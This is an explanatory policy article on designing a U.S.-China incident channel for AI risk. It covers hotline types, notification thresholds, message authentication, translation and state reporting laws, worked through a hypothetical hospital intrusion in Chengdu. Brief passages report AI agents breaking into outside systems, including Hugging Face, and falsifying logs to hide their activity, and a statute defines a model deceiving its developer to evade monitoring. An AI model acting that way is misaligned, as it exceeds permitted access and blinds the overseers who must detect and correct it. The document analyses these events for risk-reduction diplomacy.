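# Official U.S.-China Communication Channels on AI Risk: What They Require, Why They Form Slowly and What Sets Them in Motion

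## What an official AI channel is and why the two governments want one

An official AI channel lets people authorized to speak for the U.S. and Chinese governments communicate about dangerous events involving artificial intelligence. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set one up. The main problem it addresses comes from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent from one country enters a power grid or a hospital network in the other, the victim sees the intrusion but not its cause. The cause might be a software fault, a test that went out of control, a criminal who misused the agent, or a military order.

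Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, made this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his central point: if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He was extrapolating from real cases. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had acknowledged that its agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an American operation, but China would have had more.

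The same thing could happen in the other direction. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, lists the Chinese company Tencent with Anthropic, Google and Meta among developers whose agents have hacked their own companies, outside businesses or even governments. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, describes the danger much as LaRoche does. In the opening essay of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, she warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent, and that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis.

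In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, divides a military AI crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The cause, whether a technical failure or a government's decision, belongs to the initiation phase. The other state sees only the action and its effects before it has to choose a response. On this model, an official channel lets the first state tell the people choosing that response something about the cause.

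They may have to choose quickly. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, worries about automated exchanges in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes that reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for such cases, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The worst case involves nuclear weapons. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that a stray agent could reach networks on which nuclear command and control depends, and that the 2022 American nuclear posture review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks of "high consequence". Many things would have to go wrong in a row for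 that to happen. Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered military crisis, so the case for a channel rests more on the size of the possible harm and the channel's low cost than on a forecast.

Under Jiang's proposal, one government could usefully tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hour, a government could probably say honestly only that it was still investigating. VOA, the American state broadcaster, cites a Reuters account of nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that relied on falsified logs could give the other a false reassurance in good faith.

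A real attacker would also call the intrusion an accident, so a message alone cannot settle the matter. The message is more credible if it arrives before the victim complains and includes technical details that help the victim shut the intrusion down, since an attacker would be reluctant to hand those over. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, calls for crisis channels to include technical means of telling genuine failures from hostile acts. Nobody seems to have shown how that would work for an AI agent.

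### Three arrangements that go by the name of hotline

Press reports use "hotline" for almost any promise to talk, and this hides differences that matter in a crisis.

A hotline in the strict sense is a standing direct link between governments for urgent messages, with named users at both ends. It saves officials the time they would otherwise spend looking for the right counterpart. But it cannot make a government send a message, and it is useless if nobody answers. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023.

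Incident notification is an agreed practice in which one government tells the other about a defined kind of event, within a set time and in a set form. Doctors in many countries have a similar duty to report any measles case they diagnose to the health authority, whether or not they think the case is important. Between governments, such a duty removes some of the discretion of an official who might otherwise stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of a superior. The agreement must define the event and set a notification threshold, which is the level of severity above which a report is due. It cannot cover events that the reporting government has not heard about.

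Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree on what they had to tell each other about nuclear accidents until 1971, when they signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. That agreement also covered warnings of planned missile launches. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed an AI counterpart to both the hotline and the agreement. It could include notice of major training runs (the long computations that produce new models) and of newly deployed military AI systems. Giving such notice asks much more of a government than reporting an accident, because it tells a rival about plans.

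The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a U.S.-Soviet agreement of 1987, do both jobs. They keep a secure link open around the clock and use it for the notices that arms control agreements require. Al-Sayed thinks that using short, formatted messages for AI could also lead officials to settle technical and organisational questions, since they would need the answers to fill in the form. She points out that the analogy is imperfect because nuclear notices concern a government's own weapons, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models. A government may therefore learn of an AI incident only when a company chooses to report it.

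A standing dialogue is a series of regular, scheduled meetings between the same offices. Governments can use it to settle what counts as an incident, compare how they test models, and get to know the people they will contact in an emergency. It is far too slow to handle the emergency itself, and it can go on for years without producing anything. Ruhl warned in 2024 that the diplomats would need risk-reduction measures quickly if the talks were to be more than a talk shop.

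The September agreement provides for a dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. It is unclear whether the channel will only allow each government to warn the other or will also require it to do so. The public wording from September does not include a duty to notify. Before the summit, American officials had proposed a dialogue that would serve as a mechanism for notification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel through which either side can promptly warn the other of serious incidents. The word "can" suggests that warnings would be optional, but it comes from a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*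 (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and may not be his exact wording.

All three arrangements are confidence-building measures, which lower the chance of one state misreading another and usually stop short of a treaty. War on the Rocks distinguishes them from arms control. The September arrangements have no enforcement or verification, would not restrain either country's AI development and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. These limits make them weak but also help explain why two rivals could accept them. R. David Edelman, a former U.S. official, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks depend on mutual interest and do not need mutual trust.

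Official channels do require some disclosure, though, which carries risks. Colin Kahl, in another reply to Sisson, notes that the transparency required to build confidence in AI may expose security weaknesses or invite espionage. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that how long an incident channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

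### Who can speak for a government

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official, between people authorised to speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are among non-officials, such as scholars, retired officers and former diplomats. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the non-officials but attend in a private capacity, so a foreign ministry's AI specialist could comment on a draft without committing the ministry to it.

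Track 2 has the longer record on AI. Brookings and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. By June 2026 it had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. Other Track 2 contacts are single visits. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China about two weeks before the two countries' leaders met there in May 2026. They went to discuss loss of control over AI systems, and did so "not as government representatives".

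Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, acknowledges that "we are not the government". Participants explore ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap, and the governments keep "total deniability" about the results. He adds that serving officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so someone else has to do that work. The dialogue produces ideas and vocabulary that officials can use or ignore.

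Deniability is useful for trying out a definition, but it makes a message almost worthless in an emergency. Suppose a Tsinghua professor calls a Brookings colleague to say that the agents inside an American water utility are not a Chinese operation. The professor may be sincere, but has no way of knowing what Chinese military or intelligence services are doing, cannot order anyone to stop, and will not be held responsible if the assurance is false. A government can at least ask its own services and order a halt, and it loses credibility if it lies. For the same reasons, only officials in Track 1 talks can promise that their government will report future incidents. An official may still not learn the truth about a private company's agent, but has powers to find out that a scholar lacks.

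Xiao, Sisson, Sun and Jiang are longtime acquaintances who have all taken part in the same Track 2 dialogue. Their similar descriptions of the accident problem show that the idea has spread between the two expert communities, but they are weaker evidence that the two governments reached the same view independently.

### Which events count as AI incidents

Here, an AI incident means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, by accident or misuse. The two governments have published no shared definition. In written comments to the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

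VOA reports that Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Four kinds of event come up repeatedly in the discussion, and some fit her division more easily than others.

An official channel is best suited to accidents in development, such as when agents broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. A similar case is an agent that exceeds its instructions after deployment. Triolo expects that a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. In both cases, the government that has to explain the incident has a motive to notify the other, because silence could look like guilt.

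Misuse by third parties counts as a deliberate attack, but neither government is the attacker. Edelman says that both countries fear AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. Warning the other government about a shared danger should be politically easier than making a confession. Ruhl imagines a related case in which China learns that an advanced AI system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might then have minutes to act together.

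Military use is the hardest to classify. A drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, another of Ruhl's examples, is an accident with a weapon. Sisson's more detailed scheme for military crises separates technical failures from government uses of AI, and divides the government uses into intentional and "accidental/unauthorized" ones. If a commander launches an AI-enabled cyber operation without permission, the attack is deliberate but the government did not intend it. A notification duty could cover that attack, but it could hardly cover one the government ordered, since no state will report its own secret operation. A hotline is still useful in those cases, because the victim can use it to demand an explanation or give a warning.

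Experts also differ on how serious an event must be to warrant a message. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do serious physical or economic damage. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally carried out a cyberattack on it. Triolo's trigger is unauthorised access, which would cover many more events, including some that hurt nobody. Chan's threshold would keep the number of messages down, but a warning sent after the hospital has shut down comes too late to prevent the harm. Sisson would have messages about nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance, reach both leaders quickly.

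### Where matters stand in December 2026

The two governments have agreed to the channel in principle. Trump and Xi were due to take it further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but neither government appears to have published a text that says who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert. In early December, Trager still called the two countries' attempts to cooperate on AI safety weak. Official talks on AI risk go back to an agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2023, so the two governments took almost three years to agree on even an outline of an incident channel.

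## How a warning would travel from one government to the other

A hypothetical case shows how much the two governments would have to settle before the channel could carry a useful warning. An American company assigns an AI agent to collect published statistics on the side effects of a drug. At 2 a.m. on a Wednesday in China, which in winter is 1 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington, the agent finds a password on a public website and uses it to enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu. At 3 a.m. an engineer at the company notices the traffic and stops the agent, but it has already left a small program on one of the hospital's servers. At 6 a.m. the program shuts down the database of laboratory results, and until 11 a.m. surgeons postpone operations and ambulances take patients elsewhere.

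None of this has happened, but the first half is close to a real event. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

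A warning would be most useful in Chengdu if it arrived before 6 a.m. That leaves three hours for the company to tell its government, for officials to write and send a message, and for someone in China to believe it and find the right server.

### The decision to notify

The American government can't decide anything until it hears about the intrusion. In Chengdu's case, the company's engineer happened to notice it. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* notes that no monitoring system caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, or a separate swarm that ran a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers noticed. Domestic reporting law determines whether a company that notices an intrusion has to tell anyone in government.

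An official in Washington then has to decide whether the event falls under the agreement. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council described one for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both and treats the terms as equivalent, which they probably are. But if American officials took "SI" to cover only the most advanced systems, Beijing could count an event caused by a cheap agent built on last year's model as an incident when Washington would not.

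It is also unclear which government would have to send the warning. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* describes a channel for serious incidents involving each country's models. The Chengdu agent belongs to an American company, which could have built it on a model that a Chinese developer released for anyone to download. Making the operator's government responsible would work better than making the model developer's government responsible, because the operator can stop the agent and has its logs.

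Even with a shared definition of an AI incident, an official who would rather not send a warning could find a reason not to. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh's preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers human life or property in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. At 3 a.m. the Chengdu agent has entered a network but has not visibly endangered anyone. At 6 a.m. it has, but an outage at one hospital may not require a large-scale response.

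Two rules agreed beforehand would make that harder. The deadline could run from the moment the government learns of the event, so that nobody waits for a full explanation. A named duty officer could have authority to send a first notice without asking a minister. If neither rule exists, the most likely failure is that lawyers and officials are still discussing the draft when the database goes down.

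### Where to set the threshold

Triolo suggested to VOA that unauthorised access by an agent could be a trigger. The Chengdu case meets that test from 2 a.m., so a notice is due as soon as the government hears from the company. If the test were serious physical or economic harm, which is Chan's focus, the case would qualify only from 6 a.m.

Under a trigger based on harm, Washington also might not learn that a notice was due until Beijing complained. The company's logs show that the agent got in, but only the hospital knows that its laboratory database is down. Chan, though, was predicting where the two sides would focus, not drafting a rule.

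To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that in one year Washington learns of 120 cases in which AI agents run by American companies entered Chinese systems without permission. Six cases end in serious harm. Fifteen involve hospitals, power, water or banks, including five of the six harmful ones.

| Trigger | Alerts in the year | Alerts about cases that end in serious harm | Can the alert come before the harm? | Chengdu case |
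|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access (Triolo) | 120 | 6 | Yes | Covered from 2 a.m. |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | 6 | 6 | No | Covered from 6 a.m. |
| Unauthorised access to a listed kind of system | 15 | 5 | Yes | Covered from 2 a.m., if hospitals are on the list |

With the low threshold, Chinese duty officers would receive more than two alerts a week, and 19 out of 20 would concern events in which nobody was seriously hurt. The officers might soon treat every alert as routine, including the one from Chengdu. Over a year, Beijing would also learn from the alerts which American companies lose control of their agents, how often, and which Chinese systems those agents can enter. However, frequent messages could also help keep the channel in working order, which is why Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges.

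The high threshold would mean one alert every two months and much less disclosure. But every alert would come after the harm, and officials would get little practice. They could also argue over what counts as "serious" while the hospital waited.

A list of protected systems looks like the best compromise of the three, although in this example it misses one harmful case, perhaps at a logistics firm that nobody thought to include. Jiang has already proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare, according to The Straits Times. The governments would have to list types of system rather than particular networks, because naming the networks each country most wants to protect would also identify targets for attack.

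*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the type of incident and the "level of risk materialization" as separate design choices. The second determines whether people report only actual harm or also events that could have caused it. Negotiators could therefore keep Chan's focus on serious harm and add the words "or could cause". The 1986 nuclear accident notification convention similarly covers radiation releases that could affect another country. With this addition, the Chengdu intrusion would qualify at 3 a.m., provided the duty officer knew the network belonged to a hospital.

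Numerical triggers would leave less to judgement. An unsigned brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, sets them at death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. The Chengdu outage meets the third trigger at 7 a.m. But a single patient's death would not trigger a report on its own, while a fairly minor fault at a large company easily could, because the losses could exceed $200,000. The brief also allows 48 hours for the report, which is reasonable for recording past failures but too slow for a hospital that needs to remove a program by dawn.

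The governments can set different thresholds for different purposes. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers for when and how each side uses the channel, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In the hypothetical year above, the 15 cases on the list could go out as urgent alerts and the other 105 in a monthly summary. Duty officers would have fewer urgent alerts to handle, but Beijing would still learn just as much about American companies by the end of the year.

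### Reaching the right counterpart

It is now 3:30 a.m. in China, and the American duty officer needs a person there who is awake, allowed to take the message and able to get it to an engineer. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes Sun Chenghao on the need for designated points of contact, incident classification and emergency procedures to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Each side would also need after-hours phone numbers and a substitute for every contact, and would have to tell the other whenever a contact changed.

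Many offices could claim responsibility for handling a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies that could contribute to diplomacy with China on reducing AI risks, none of them clearly in charge of it, and describes a parallel problem in Beijing. One pairing that Elmgren and Koh suggest would put the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry in the lead, with a technical agency supporting each. A foreign ministry can recognise a diplomatic message at once but is less likely to know what to do with a list of server addresses, so the technical agency should receive a copy at the same time.

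Using the military link would be a mistake in this case. The Defense Telephone Link between the Pentagon and the Chinese military requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, so the call would come on Friday, well over a day after the hospital had recovered. A call from the Pentagon about a hospital in Chengdu might also suggest to Chinese officers that the American military was involved in the incident. Elmgren and Koh also prefer civilian agencies, but their reason is that political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first.

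### What the message contains and what it gives away

A useful first message from Washington could be very short. It would say that a private American company's AI agent entered the hospital's network at 2 a.m., that the company stopped it at 3 a.m., and that the agent may have left a program behind. It would give the program's name and location, say the cause is under investigation, and promise an update by 5 a.m.

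Under the unsigned brief, a warning would include a model card (a developer's summary of what a model can do and where it fails), the nature of the failure, the containment status, a summary of the impact and the follow-up measures. Of these, the hospital needs the containment status. Washington cannot yet describe the impact, because the damage is in Chengdu. The model card reveals the most and helps the hospital least, so Washington could hold it until the review or leave it out.

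Even the short message reveals that the model can get into a hospital network without human help. A full account of how the company's safeguards failed would help anyone who wanted to repeat the intrusion. American officials would be especially reluctant to write one now. The Straits Times reports that on 8 September three U.S. agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

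The message also reveals that an American company now holds records of how the hospital's servers are connected. If the Chinese side replies that the program has spread to two other hospitals, Washington learns how those networks connect and how quickly Chinese engineers noticed the spread.

Protecting intelligence sources is probably the hardest problem. If the company never noticed the AI agent but an American intelligence agency did, because it was already watching the hospital's internet provider, a warning would reveal that surveillance to Beijing. Washington might stay silent, or spend the three hours working out how to attribute the information to someone else.

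A fixed form can limit all of this. Officials could choose from broad categories for the kind of system and the severity, and give the addresses and file names that defenders need without explaining the flaw that let the agent in. Elmgren and Koh would confine the channel to factual, technical information and exclude attribution and intelligence exchange. They suggest building the form from existing templates, including the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. According to EconoTimes, Chan also thinks cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical details.

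The form should have no space for how the sender learned of the event. If American messages usually named the company that reported the event, Beijing would infer from a blank that the information came from spying. Any other optional field that officials normally fill in carries the same risk.

### Authentication and translation

The Chinese duty officer has to know that the message really comes from the U.S. government. A criminal could forge a warning to make the hospital disconnect its servers, and AI tools make it easy to imitate an official's voice by phone. A digital signature solves most of this problem. The sender's computer uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a word, the check fails. Officials would have to exchange public keys beforehand, preferably in person, and agree on how to replace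 a key pair if the secret key is stolen.

The two governments would also need a second route, such as a call back to a number already on file, in case the incident has disabled the main link. Regular test messages would show whether the keys still work. Without tests, a failure would likely have a mundane cause, such as an expired certificate.

A valid signature proves only who sent the message. It has no bearing on whether the contents are true.

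Translation can also change a warning's meaning. English separates "safety" from "security", whereas Chinese commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both. A reader in Beijing could therefore take an American notice of an "AI safety incident" to mean an AI security incident, which sounds much more like an attack. "Unauthorised" is ambiguous even in English, since it could mean that the hospital, the company or the U.S. government had not given permission. A tired translator could also mistake a reference to an AI "agent" for a reference to a spy.

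The Track 2 teams have worked on this problem for years. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* grew out of the American and Chinese teams' decision to write parallel glossaries, so that each could see what the other meant. It first appeared in August 2024, and the teams had added ten terms by January 2026. But a glossary does not remove a political disagreement about a word. Kimmel, a former U.S. diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that "safety" and "controllability" can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's technology from foreigners. An urgent message would be safer without such words. Numbered categories with approved text in both languages would do for most fields, and the sender could attach the original wording of the rest.

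### Why a true warning may not be believed

By 4 a.m. the Chinese side has an authentic, readable message, but its contents may still be a lie. Early on, The Diplomat (2024) identified a key question for any official talks: how to share information about incidents so that the other country will believe it and act on it.

Jiang (2026) describes mutual trust in cybersecurity as very low and reports that Chinese strategists see uncertainty about who is behind a cyberattack as a cause of miscalculation. Kimmel gives an example of such distrust undermining an agreement. In 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise was short-lived. A message that mainly denies intent has the same weakness, and an attacker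 could send one to gain a few hours to finish the attack or remove the evidence.

A message saying that an incident was an accident is more convincing if it includes help that an attacker would rarely give, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to send an "it was an accident" message after 90% of accidents and, as cover, after 60% of attacks. Such a message raises their estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50% to 60% (0.45 divided by 0.75). Now suppose that the message includes working instructions for removing the program before it runs, and that they expect such a message after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Their estimate then rises from 50% to about 89%. More suspicious officials, who began at 20%, would end at 27% after the bare message and 67%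 after the detailed one.

So the message should contain things that Chinese engineers can check for themselves. Washington could predict that a named program will run at 6 a.m., and the engineers could look for it at 4:30. If some of the company's agents are still running elsewhere, the company could shut them down at an agreed minute while the engineers watch the traffic stop. Records from a cloud provider that neither the agent nor the company could alter would also help, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face forged their logs, which makes the company's own records weak evidence. The warning would also be more believable if the same agent had entered an American hospital that night and the company had said so in public.

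A patient attacker could imitate much of this, so good evidence makes an accident a more likely explanation but doesn't prove it. The attacker could reveal an intrusion that it no longer needed and keep a better one hidden. It could also put harmful code in the removal instructions, so the Chinese engineers should first try them on a copy of the server.

### The receiver's check and decision

In the spring of 2026, American forces came close to acting on false information about China. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that a U.S. Special Operations Command analyst used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. No notification agreement would have covered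 this case, because the error arose inside one government. But the case shows that officials under pressure can start to act on a machine's output before anyone has checked it, and a Chinese security service could make the same mistake about an intrusion in Chengdu.

It would help if the Chinese government decided separately whether the hospital should look for the program and how to judge the American explanation. The hospital can search its server with very little effort even if every official in Beijing thinks Washington is lying.

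The political decision may be slow. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, is sceptical of the existing military hotline partly because Chinese officials will not want to communicate until top leaders have settled on a response. That "may take days if not longer", The Straits Times quotes her as writing. Elmgren and Koh think China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, could pass notifications to engineers without first sending them up the political chain, which is one attraction of using it as a technical contact. If they are right, the hospital could be safe by 5 a.m. even if Beijing sends no political reply until Friday.

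Washington would need to know that someone had read the message. The governments could agree that the receiver will acknowledge a warning within 30 minutes, and that doing so confirms receipt but carries no other commitment. Otherwise, American officials would find silence hard to interpret and might start to prepare for retaliation.

They would also have to agree on how a receiver may use a notice. According to the unsigned brief, a system is likely to be most feasible if reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. If Beijing published the Chengdu message as a confession, Washington would hesitate to send another. Confidentiality would be limited, since patients would notice the cancelled operations and journalists would ask why, so a joint press statement prepared in advance would be useful. LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, criticises the countries for still having no common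 understanding of how to respond to an incident, so this work has barely begun.

### Follow-up messages and the joint review

The first message will probably contain mistakes. Suppose the company finds at 5 a.m. that the agent had also entered a clinic in Chongqing. To a suspicious reader, the correction looks as if the sender is changing its story under pressure. It looks more normal if the governments have agreed that a first notice is provisional, that updates follow at fixed intervals, and that the sender marks what has changed in each one. Every message about Chengdu should carry the same case number, so that nobody mistakes an update for a second attack. In a closing message, the sender should say whether the company has accounted for all its agents.

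Weeks later the two governments would compare the American and Chinese timelines, agree on a cause if they could, and change the form or the threshold if either had caused delay. The brief proposes giving this review to a working group of developers from both countries. Developers would understand the evidence best, but they compete with each other, and an American company is unlikely to show its logs to firms that its government accuses of copying models. Government engineers could do the review instead and question the company separately. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the notification plan.

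A review can also turn into a quarrel. Kimmel recalls that past U.S.-China efforts "devolved into energetic airings of grievances". To avoid this, the review would have to cover only what happened between 2 a.m. and 11 a.m. and leave compensation and blame to other diplomats, which will be hard if a patient has died.

### Two designs for the whole path

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by IAPS in 2026, propose an institution to handle most of this work. Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) would have four functions:

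1. developing shared definitions and taxonomies for AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic governance;
3. establishing procedures for notifying the other side of AI incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

A coordinating group led by an appointed representative from each side would run the dialogue, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the cabinet-level talks the two countries began in 2009. Subgroups, each with its own lead agencies, would report to it and should include technical officials, people from industry, and military and non-military cybersecurity representatives. Godek and Elmgren adapt the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The two sides would handle military AI problems in the physical world, such as a stray drone, through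 those maritime talks and other existing defence channels.

They recommend introducing AIRID in phases. The functions have a natural order, because officials cannot write a notification procedure until they have defined an incident, and cannot hold a review until there has been an incident or exercise. Godek and Elmgren argue from precedent that U.S.-China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. AIRID's scope is not especially narrow, because it has four functions and its subgroups span military and civilian cybersecurity. The phased start is presumably meant to keep the early work manageable. The lighter channel that Elmgren and Koh describe, which would be civilian, voluntary and limited to communication, could serve as AIRID's third function.

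Ruhl's 2024 proposal in Lawfare starts with the need for speed. He recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand its telegrams to a messenger and hope that he went straight to the Western Union office. Ruhl wants a link for both civilian and military AI incidents. The governments could set up a new line or simply agree explicitly to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines, which they could do quickly. He would pair the link with his proposed agreement on what to report, which would be modelled on the 1971 accord and might cover training runs. He expects these measures to be easier to negotiate than disputes over chips, but warns that both governments would have to build a habit of using the line.

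In the Chengdu case, an agreement to use existing lines would let Washington call that night, even if the two governments had never defined an incident. But the official who answered would have no form, no agreed vocabulary and perhaps no engineer to ask. A leaders' hotline also seems excessive for one hospital, though it would suit Ruhl's case of the runaway system from a third country. AIRID would give the duty officers a form and a familiar counterpart, but only after officials had finished the definitions. Ruhl's notices of training runs would not have helped in the Chengdu case.

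The proposals also divide military from civilian matters differently. If the Chengdu hospital belonged to the Chinese military, Ruhl's line would still cover the intrusion. Under AIRID, the intrusion would fall to the cybersecurity representatives, and the two governments would need to decide in advance whether military or civilian representatives took the lead.

The September 2026 agreement includes a dialogue and a separate incident channel, so it is closer to AIRID than to a hotline alone. The governments could still use Ruhl's quicker option and agree to accept AI warnings on existing lines while officials work on the form.

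## What each government must be able to do at home

In the Chengdu example, the American duty officer depended on a private engineer noticing the stray agent and a private company choosing to call. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Both countries now have some reporting rules, but lawmakers and regulators wrote them for domestic purposes. Neither government could rely on its rules to learn that one of its own companies had caused harm abroad.

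### What American developers have to report

The clearest American duties come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of "frontier" models, those whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, any of four events qualifies:

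1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

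A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

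The Chengdu intrusion would probably trigger neither deadline. At 3 a.m. nobody has been injured, and the losses at one hospital are far below $1 billion. On a literal reading, the 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk, and three of the four definitions of such an incident require harm that has already happened. Even if a patient died, the duty to report would fall on the company that trained the model, which may not be the company that ran the agent.

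New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition with a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after deciding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying the deadline with a long internal inquiry. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

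Neither California nor New York has to share the reports it receives with the federal government. California's emergency office and attorney general "may" do so after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The New York office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, has similar discretion. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the reports California shares with its own legislators and governor may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets. The forms require only the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally, which is too little information for an engineer in Chengdu to find the affected server.

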